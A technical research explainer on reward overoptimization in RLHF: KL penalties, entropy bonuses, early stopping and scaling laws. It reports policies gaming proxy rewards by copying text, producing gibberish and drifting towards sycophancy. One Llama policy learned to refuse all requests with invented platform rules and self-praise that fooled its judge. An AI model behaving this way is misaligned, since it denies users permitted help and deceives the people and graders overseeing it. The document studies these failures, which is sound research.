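Labelers may have preferred copied summaries both because they were accurate and because they were easy to check. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policies were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, while the original GPT-2 was accurate in six on each. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to human summaries that the researchers also considered accurate.

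The KL penalty had little effect on this error because GPT-2 already copied some sentences. By OpenAI's figures, before fine-tuning it copied about 8% of its sentences from news articles and 4% from Reddit posts. Always copying would therefore add roughly 2.5 nats of KL divergence per sentence on news, if the policy kept the reference model's relative probabilities among copied sentences. At the β of 0.1 used for news, that lowers the objective by a quarter of a standard deviation of reward. On Reddit, where β was 0.03, the reduction would be about a tenth of a standard deviation.

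However, the reference model's copying rate can't fully explain how much the trained policy copies. The researchers also started training from a version of GPT-2 that they had first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. That model copied about 16% of its sentences on news, twice as often as the original, yet further training raised the figure only to 30%. On Reddit the final figure was 6%. Labelers preferred the policies that copied heavily to these ones by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news, so more copying would probably have earned more reward. Training may just not have found it. On news, copying also had less room to improve accuracy, since 19 of 30 summaries from the fine-tuned model were already accurate, but on Reddit only eight of 30 were.

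Some of the copying looked intelligent. On news articles, the policy began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% when the article opened with an uninformative label. The original GPT-2 also avoided such openings, so the researchers don't credit the reward for this skill. They say they failed to detect and penalize the copying during training, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of checking labels as they arrived.

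### Training with and without a penalty since 2025

Later experiments compare training with and without the KL penalty more directly, using larger models and several kinds of reward. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The trained model won 40.2% of comparisons with the penalty and 7.2% without it, far below the 25.6% won by the model it started from. Its KL divergence was 9.2 nats with the penalty and 192.6 without it.

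*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger collapse on school mathematics problems. A small language model, given the correct answer, scored each of the policy's answers from 1 to 5. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters answered 37.5% of test problems correctly before training, 55.5% after training with a KL penalty, and 1.9% after training without one. This result apparently comes from a single run. In three runs with a policy a third of the size, the averages were 24.2% with the penalty and 20.7% without, a difference within the spread between runs.

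Ackermann and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a sounder reward, a program that checked the answer and its format. The gap nearly vanished for the larger policy, which reached 72.4% with the penalty and 72.9% without it. The smaller policy did better without the penalty, at 52.1% against 44.2%. Consistent with this, Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent models have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, though others keep it for stability.

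Xu and colleagues get a similar result by changing the reward model. Their method fine-tunes the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling would pick, while still training it to predict the human preferences in its data. This is meant to remove overestimates that a policy could exploit. On the corrected reward, the policy trained without a penalty won 40.8% of comparisons and the one trained with a penalty won 36.0%. The unpenalized policy had a divergence of 114 nats, so a large divergence doesn't imply bad summaries, and the failed policy's 192.6 nats isn't enough by itself to show that its output was gibberish.

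He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text. In one task, the reward measured whether the image contained the right objects in the right number and arrangement. In another, it measured whether a program could read the words that the prompt asked for. The closest comparison is between runs with β = 0 and β = 0.01 and otherwise similar setups. On the object task, the proxy reward rose from 0.63 before training to 0.94 without the penalty and 0.81 with it. The score from a human-preference model that was not used in training fell from 9.70 to 6.91 without the penalty, but rose to 10.17 with it. Image diversity dropped by about a quarter without the penalty and barely changed with it.

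| Experiment | Measure | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues, ordinary reward model | Wins against human summaries | 25.6% | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, corrected reward model | Wins against human summaries | 25.6% | 40.8% | 36.0% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, 1.5B policy, language model as judge | Problems solved | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
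| Ackermann and colleagues, 1.5B policy, rule-based reward | Problems solved | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| He and colleagues, object task | Separate preference score | 9.70 | 6.91 | 10.17 |
| He and colleagues, text task | Separate preference score | 9.70 | 8.32 | 9.89 |

The penalty also held back useful learning. He and colleagues trained the image model on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which it had almost never managed before. It got the number right 9% of the time at β = 0.04, 27% at β = 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. On the numbers it had trained on, it was right 56% of the time at β = 0.01 and 77% with no penalty.

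### Readable failures without a penalty

A policy trained without any KL penalty can also fail in fluent English. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large language model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used those models as judges in policy training. Some judges gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

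Nearly all the policies trained on the judges that scored directly reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but all of them ended up doing badly when judged by gpt-oss-120b. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' formula puts the penalty in the GRPO loss. According to Shah and colleagues' analysis, the usual estimator does little to discourage new kinds of output when it is used there. This can be at most part of the explanation, because He and colleagues put their penalty in the same place and it helped.

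When the judges reasoned before scoring and there was no penalty, one policy, trained from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, instead learned to refuse requests. Asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it replied that platform rules forbade it to write text of any kind, added a marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal as correct, and then made up a rule banning that request. The researchers read 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The policy scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, which failed to detect the trick even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy also beat a Google model about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing.

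This result limits the claim that the penalty decides between gibberish and fluency. With no penalty, the optimal policy writes whatever the judge scores highest. A sentiment classifier could give nonsense a nearly perfect score. A judge that reasons about an answer in words is presumably less likely to give nonsense a high score, so the errors that yield the most reward may occur in readable text. The starting model matters too, since Llama-3.1-8B already refused some requests, and training could build on those refusals.

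### Sorting the failures

Few of these papers grade whether the failures they observe are fluent or gibberish. Ackermann et al. mention excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which are odd formatting around an answer and fit neither category well. He et al. describe noisy, unrealistic images with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts. Their printed examples still show recognizable scenes, so image quality can fall a long way without the picture becoming meaningless. The invented policies in Liu's paper are grammatical, but any user would see at once that they don't answer the request. Output can therefore be readable without looking normal, and a win rate measures neither property.

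Training can produce nonsense even when the reward scores it badly. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post about a small experiment, used a reward that favoured summaries close to 20 characters long and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The policy ended up filling its 256-token limit with random numbers, which was far too long to score well. Once every response to a prompt had the same length, they all received the same reward, so training had no reward differences to learn from. The measured divergence then settled at about 0.05, probably because the reference model also tends to continue a run of numbers with more numbers. If that figure is an average per token, the divergence over the whole response was only about 13 nats. Patterned nonsense can diverge much less from the reference model than random tokens do, so a KL penalty does less to prevent it.

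The penalty changes which outputs the policy favours and also slows the rise of the proxy reward, and most of the comparisons don't separate these effects either. He et al. compared policies after the same number of training steps, when the unpenalized one had a much higher proxy reward. Some of its lower quality may come from further optimization, and the penalized policy might also have declined if trained to the same score. Comparing the two at equal proxy reward would better separate the effects.

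A high score may also not show whether a policy has learned fluent misbehaviour or gibberish. Xu and colleagues tested their corrected reward model on film reviews, using another model to estimate the probability that the text was positive. The paper treats this estimate as the ground truth. The policy trained on the corrected reward without a KL penalty scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward with one. Ziegler's repeated "easily easily easily" scored 99.97% on a similar measure.

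## Does an entropy bonus keep behaviour coherent?

Mathematically, an entropy bonus is also a KL penalty, but towards a reference model that picks every token uniformly at random, so the optimal policy can be mostly noise. In practice, the bonus often does less harm than this suggests, mainly because training starts from a model that already writes well.

### A penalty towards random tokens

Suppose there are N possible responses, and let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of them probability 1/N. The policy's divergence from u is

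KL(π‖u) = Σ π(y) ln [N π(y)] = ln N − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Multiplying by α and rearranging gives α H(π) = α ln N − α KL(π‖u). The term α ln N is the same for every policy, so adding the bonus has the same effect as penalizing divergence from u. The earlier formula for the best policy carries over, with u in place of π0 and α in place of β. Since u is the same for every response, it cancels:

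π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Σ exp(r(y′)/α)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely, even if one is a sentence and the other is a string of random tokens.

A KL penalty also contains an entropy bonus, because −β KL(π‖π0) equals β H(π) plus β times the average of ln π0(y). The second term carries the knowledge of language. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial on entropy-regularized training, makes the same connection starting from the entropy bonus. It assumes that all actions are equally likely in advance and notes that any other prior can be included in the reward.

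Counting strings shows how much the missing term matters. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens allow about 10^113 strings of 24 tokens, the length of Ziegler's story continuations. A policy that chose evenly among them would have an entropy of 24 × ln 50,257, or about 260 nats. If fluent text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice among 20 tokens, the total for 24 tokens is about 72 nats. The bonus for noise can therefore exceed the bonus for fluent text by up to 188α, or nearly 19 points at α = 0.1, and fluent text remains the better choice only if its reward is higher by more than that difference.

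Lowering α shrinks this advantage but exposes the policy to errors in the reward. Suppose ordinary noise scores 0, every fluent answer scores 1.5, and one string of gibberish scores 8. Noise makes up nearly all of the optimal output when α is above about 0.031, and the high-scoring string does below that. Fluent text is not the most common output at any α, whereas with a KL penalty and similar rewards it was the most common over a wide range of β. This is consistent with the gibberish that Ziegler's group got with an entropy bonus, since fluent text has more than enough entropy to meet the bonus's 30-nat target.

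### Robots and games

Researchers developed entropy bonuses largely for robotics and games, where the environment excludes a lot of nonsense, much as a reference model does for text. In Levine's framework, with α = 1, the ideal probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to its probability under the physics of the environment times the exponential of its total reward. If the physics is deterministic, impossible sequences get probability zero. For a language model, the only "physics" is that each new token is added to the end of the text, so every string is possible.

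Simulated robots also face a smaller choice at each step. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, note that standard simulated robots choose three to six numbers per step, for up to about a thousand steps. A language model that reasons chooses among more than a hundred thousand tokens at each of several thousand steps. A robot that moves at random is still useless, so the reward has to outweigh the bonus there too, but the bonus is much smaller.

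Varied behaviour can make a policy more reliable when its environment changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained policies to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained without an entropy bonus had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle. The one trained with a bonus used many routes, and some of them still worked. In another task, policies inserted a peg into a hole, and the researchers moved the hole in the worst direction they could find. Only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both policies failed at larger shifts.

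They also prove a result about changes to the reward. It assumes that the dynamics stay fixed, that the reward r is finite, and that the policy gives every action some probability in every state. With α = 1, the policy's expected reward plus its entropy then equals the lowest reward it can expect under any alternative reward function r̃ that satisfies

E[Σₜ ln Σₐ exp(r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a))] ≤ ε

for some positive constant ε. The inner sum runs over all actions a (it is an integral if actions are continuous), and the average is over the states sₜ that the policy visits. The condition allows rewards that are not much lower than r. Because of the exponential, lowering the reward of one action by 10 multiplies its term in the sum by about 22,000, so the allowance runs out quickly. An action that the proxy reward scores highly and the true reward scores very low will usually fall outside the guarantee,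 unless the policy rarely visits the states where it is available. Overoptimization tends to find exactly such actions.

A second theorem covers changes to the dynamics, such as a new obstacle, provided that rewards are positive and the dynamics have finite entropy. To guarantee robustness for the reward r, developers must train on a more pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of r and the randomness of the next state. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on, and that it is robust only when α is fairly large.

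All of this holds even if r is not what the designers want. If they specify the wrong target for the puck, the entropy bonus makes the policy get the puck to that wrong place more reliably despite obstacles, because the policy knows many routes.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of candidate rewards, some training reward also protects against errors about the goal. Training on it with an entropy bonus gives the policy that does best in the worst case across that set. But the proof sets this reward to the logarithm of that policy's own action probabilities, so the designers would already need to know the policy to write the reward.

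### Collapse and explosion in reasoning models

The recent evidence on language models comes mostly from training them to reason, usually on problems with checkable answers. Developers add an entropy bonus during this training to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy settles early on nearly identical answers and stops finding better ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens that training keeps making more likely because they appear in responses that scored better than average.

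Too large a bonus produces the opposite, an entropy explosion. Jiang and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus of α = 0.005, and entropy exploded at step 40. By then the model was choosing its first token almost evenly from the whole vocabulary, and its answers were largely meaningless. At α = 0.001, entropy did not explode.

Other groups found similarly narrow margins. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs with five values of α on a model of the same size. Entropy fell towards zero at the smallest value, 0.0001, while at the other four it rose sharply and the model collapsed. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run at α = 0.05 that drove the policy to the uniform distribution. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), accuracy dropped suddenly and response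 length increased sharply at α = 0.1, although smaller increases in α had improved accuracy on the harder of two datasets.

| Study | α | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0.0001 | Entropy falls towards zero |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Entropy eventually rises sharply; model collapses |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.001 | No explosion |
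| Jiang and colleagues | 0.005 | Meaningless text at step 40 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.05 | Uniform distribution over tokens |
| *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* | 0.1 | Accuracy drops suddenly; responses lengthen |

The coefficients are only roughly comparable because some papers define the bonus as a sum over tokens and others as an average. Even within one setup, a value that works on one dataset can fail on another. With α = 0.001, the Skywork team saw entropy fall steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rise steadily on another. In *Magistral*, a report on Mistral's reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a fixed coefficient for a 3-billion-parameter model. The model's entropy fell on mathematics alone and exploded on a mixture of mathematics and code.

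The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on response length. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. Entropy coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped when they capped responses at 512 tokens for mathematics and 32 for Countdown. On mathematics, every coefficient they tried did harm once the cap reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points with the 32-token cap and by 64.1 points, to about zero, with a 512-token cap.

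Their explanation is that the bonus moves a small amount of probability, ε, to invalid tokens at every step. If one invalid token ruins a response, a response of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, that probability is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 0.03% for 8,192. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the actual decline should be less steep.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a more general version of the string count. When training with an entropy bonus has nearly converged, the bound on how far the policy falls short of the best reward includes the term

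α (T ln V − ln N*)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and N* is the number of optimal responses. If all fluent 24-token strings were optimal, this would be the 188α from before. Correct answers are much rarer than fluent ones, so the term is usually larger. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal and gave no gain with fewer than five.

### Why short runs do less damage

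Most of these calculations describe the end point of training, but real runs often stop far short of it. In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, α was 0.001, responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and there was no KL penalty. With a vocabulary of about 150,000, random tokens up to the limit would have an entropy of nearly 98,000 nats. The bonus would be roughly 98, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the optimum is random text. Yet after 300 steps the smaller model solved 56.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 57.0% without the bonus.

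The gradient of the entropy suggests why. A language model computes a score z for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The effect of one token's logit on the entropy at that position is

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) [ln π(a) + H]

The factor π(a) makes the bonus's effect on the logits of unlikely tokens tiny. Suppose two plausible tokens have probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and 50,000 others have a probability of 10⁻⁹ each. The bonus pushes up the logit of the second plausible token about ten million times as hard as the logit of any one of the others, and nearly 200 times as hard as all of theirs combined. At first, the bonus mostly evens out the probabilities of tokens that were already plausible.

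Hu and colleagues instead emphasize that the bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. Nearly all tokens are unlikely: in Qwen2.5-7B, on average fewer than five of the 152,064 have a probability above one in a million. But their measure leaves out the factor π(a), and they acknowledge that actual updates also depend on how the network turns parameters into probabilities. The two accounts are compatible if the pressure on unlikely tokens starts out weak and grows as they gain probability, which would also explain why explosions can come late and suddenly. In one of Shen's runs with a constant coefficient, entropy was stable early on but began to fluctuate drastically after step 200. The earlier example probably understates the risk, because a real network shares parameters across tokens, so one update can raise the probability of many unlikely tokens together.

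The reward also works against the entropy bonus. A checker that requires a correct final answer gives random text no reward, and training on correct answers lowers entropy. The outcome depends on the balance between the reward and the bonus, which may be why the same α has such different effects on different data.

### What replaced the plain bonus

Several replacements apply the bonus only to tokens that are already plausible under the model. Huang and colleagues use either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. Jiang and colleagues use a similar set, apply the bonus only where the model's predictions are most uncertain, and aim to keep entropy near its initial level instead of maximizing it. Shen also restricts the bonus to the most likely tokens and adjusts its coefficient during training. These restrictions restore some of the information about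 language that a uniform reference lacks.

The Skywork team kept the bonus over the whole vocabulary but switched it on only when entropy fell to a target of 0.2 or below, and adjusted its coefficient at each step. *Magistral* dropped the bonus and raised the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, so unlikely tokens that lead to good answers can become likely faster. Both teams also removed the KL penalty because it held back learning. Hu and colleagues added a random seed number to half of the prompts during training. They rewarded variety on ordinary prompts and consistency given a seed, so that different seeds would lead to different but confident lines of reasoning.

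Another approach, Clip-Cov, limits updates at the tokens that reduce entropy most, while the related KL-Cov penalizes change at those tokens. *Recipe*, a documentation page from the training library verl, reports average gains over ordinary GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on a few processors, recounts five versions of a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first and exploded in the next two. The fourth raised the update limit, which was not enough, and the fifth used Clip-Cov.

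These experiments mostly used accurate rewards, so they show when a bonus degrades text but provide little evidence about how it interacts with a flawed objective. The third task in *TRE* is closer to that case because its reward was a learned model of human preferences. For the smaller policy, the plain bonus lowered the average score from 3.24 to 3.19, while the bonus restricted to tokens covering 99% of the probability raised it to 3.88. Huang and colleagues treated that score as the true objective and did not study reward hacking, so the gain could come from better answers or from fluent answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

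## Does stopping early avoid the failure or only choose its form?

Runs with an entropy bonus often stay readable because they end long before the optimum, and early stopping does this deliberately. A developer who stops when the true reward peaks avoids the decline on average. Stopping somewhat later gives a worse policy that may still write readable text. The peak is hard to find because developers cannot measure the true reward during training.

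### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this difficulty by using a model in place of people. They defined the true reward as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

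They then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used two methods, best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. For each method, a simple curve fitted the gold score as a function of d, the square root of KL(π‖π0). The table gives the two curves, whose positive constants a and b differ between the methods.

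| Method | Gain in gold score | Peak | Gain at the peak | Gain returns to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | d(a − b d) | d = a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | At 4 times the peak's KL |
| PPO | d(a − b ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | b e^(a/b − 1) | At 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. The derivative is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b ln d − b for PPO. Both curves are flat near the top. A best-of-n policy whose divergence is 44% beyond the peak keeps 96% of the peak gain, so the decline would be hard to detect with a noisy measurement of quality.

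The curves are fitted to data and have no theory behind them. Gao's group chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The PPO curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small divergences. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores and less decline. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

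Random noise in the proxy would not by itself make true reward peak and then fall. If the reward error were normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed true reward, choosing high proxy scores would select partly for quality and partly for luck. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward on average, and the average true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

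The gold model also doesn't account for raters' errors. If raters like flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it too, and its score can keep rising while the policy becomes more sycophantic. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their setup.

### Why best-of-n stays readable

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a given number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave in a footnote:

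KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) contains the integral behind the best-of-n divergence. Each response has a rank u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

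The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. It assumes that no two draws tie. If the reference model gives its highest-scoring answer 10% of the time, the best of 1,000 draws is almost always that answer, so the divergence is only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves an upper bound that covers such cases.

The density n uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model. Even at n = 60,000, a string of gibberish with an initial probability of e^−200 rises to at most about e^−189. The decline that Gao's group measured with best-of-n therefore happened almost entirely among answers that the reference model might plausibly have written.

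### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several values of β. The gold score at a given divergence was the same for every β. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm.

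This is compatible with the formula for π*, even though β determines the whole policy in it. The formula shows only that π* has the highest expected *proxy* reward among policies with the same divergence. A policy with the same divergence and a higher proxy reward would have a higher J, but π* already maximizes J. The penalized runs fit this. The formula does not determine how the true reward compares at that divergence.

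Training without a penalty can also pass through the same policies. Suppose that each update maximizes the expected reward minus 1/s times the KL divergence from the previous policy, where s is the step size. By the formula, each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(s r(y)) and rescales. After T updates,

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(sT r(y))

which is π* with β = 1/(sT). Doubling the number of updates has the same effect as halving β. PPO differs from this ideal, but Gao's group point out that it contains an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy.

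In this idealized case, early stopping and a KL penalty select points on the same path. In the earlier three-way example, falsehoods overtake honest answers when sT reaches 5.9, and gibberish overtakes falsehoods at about 30. Almost any early stop therefore avoids the gibberish, but training has to stop much earlier to avoid the falsehoods.

Differentiating the formula shows that, as 1/β increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and true rewards over the policy's current responses. The expected true reward therefore rises as long as better responses tend to get higher proxy scores, and it peaks when the covariance reaches zero.

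But Gao's curves average over many prompts. On a prompt where the covariance is negative under the reference model, the true reward falls from the first update, so no stopping point helps. Such prompts may be common, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often favoured agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The average true reward can keep rising while the answers to those prompts get worse, so stopping at its peak limits this fluent error but doesn't remove it.

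Unlike early stopping, a KL penalty holds the policy near its final divergence even if training continues. In Gao's runs without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This complicates comparisons made at the end of training. For example, Xu and colleagues' unpenalized summarizer might have done as well as the penalized one if training had stopped at the same divergence, about 9 nats.

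Improving the reward can help more than choosing a different stopping point on the same path. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated Gao's setup with open models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a β of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. The researchers also trained five reward models on the same data and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With these rewards, a β of 0.01 was enough, and performance barely suffered.

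### A stopping rule and its price

A developer who cannot measure the true reward might still know roughly how far the proxy can be from it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns this knowledge into a stopping rule for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one.

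A policy's occupancy measure η lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it is linear in η. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and the proxy's error is the angle between its direction and that of the true reward.

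Training first moves η straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When η reaches a face of the polytope, it can't go further that way, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward. Each such turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, and the true reward may start to fall after one of them.

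Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The rule is to stop before the first update for which

(gain in expected proxy reward) / (distance η moves) < ‖R‖ sin θ

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, after projection onto the space that contains the polytope. To see why, let φ be the angle between the direction of movement and the proxy. The left side is then ‖R‖ cos φ. Some reward within θ of the proxy points up to φ + θ away from the direction of movement, and it falls if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy reward is rising at less than half of its maximum rate. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the inequality the other way round.)

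Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grids, trees and random environments. In their experiment without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle would fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

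To use the rule, a designer needs an upper bound on θ and a way to compute η. If the bound is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. If it is too high, training stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski's group suggests estimating θ from an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgment. Computing η is harder for a language model because its states are all the texts it might have written so far. Developers would have to approximate η from samples.

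### How much optimization the data can support

The size of the preference dataset is a more practical guide. Gao's group found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their proxies were barely better than chance, but found no clean law for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, where they ask how large the KL budget K should be given M comparisons.

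Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy can then improve the expected true reward by more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof combines two limits. First, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), the same square-root relationship that the formula for π* gives for normally distributed scores. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they provide no information about the rest. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the comparisons cannot exceed this limit. Aouad's group also constructs datasets and policies that achieve a gain of the same form, with a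 smaller constant.

The useful KL budget is therefore about ln(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by only about 2.3 nats. Divergence beyond this budget brings no guaranteed improvement and increases the risk of overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, optimized against them by best-of-n and by reweighting samples according to the formula for π*, and recorded the highest gain in gold score for each amount of data. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation with exact labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, it explained 99.2%, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so these data don't settle the exact form for that proxy,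 but √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with exact labels.

Both methods in these experiments chose among 8,192 responses per prompt, all sampled from the reference model, instead of training a policy. The divergence within each sample therefore could not exceed ln 8,192, or about 9 nats. Like Gao's best-of-n results, the law describes optimization among mostly readable answers. It gives an upper limit on the improvement but does not show how quickly quality falls after the peak.

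Collecting new comparisons during training also helps, with diminishing returns. If developers split a PPO run into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each, Gao's curve predicts an extra gain of b d ln k, assuming a and b stay constant and the stages' distances add up to d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a simulated gold model. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after the third.

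The same decline occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), rearrange the formula for π* to express the reward as β ln(π/π0) plus a constant, then fit the policy itself to the preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarizers of three sizes with DPO and two related methods. As the KL budget grew, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred their summaries to human ones rose and then fell. Runs with large budgets often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's PPO curve fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

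Direct methods also have a weakness that early stopping may help to contain. Their loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of anything else. Rafailov's group give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its output evenly between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives the third, which nobody rated. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data as training went on.

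### What the text looks like along the way

A falling score measures how much quality a policy has lost, but not whether its text still makes sense. The published samples suggest that faults in readable text usually appear before gibberish, and some appear before any measured decline. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization that shows up in evaluations from a vaguer decline, in which too much RLHF makes a model wordy, sycophantic or rigid even though no measurement reveals reward hacking.

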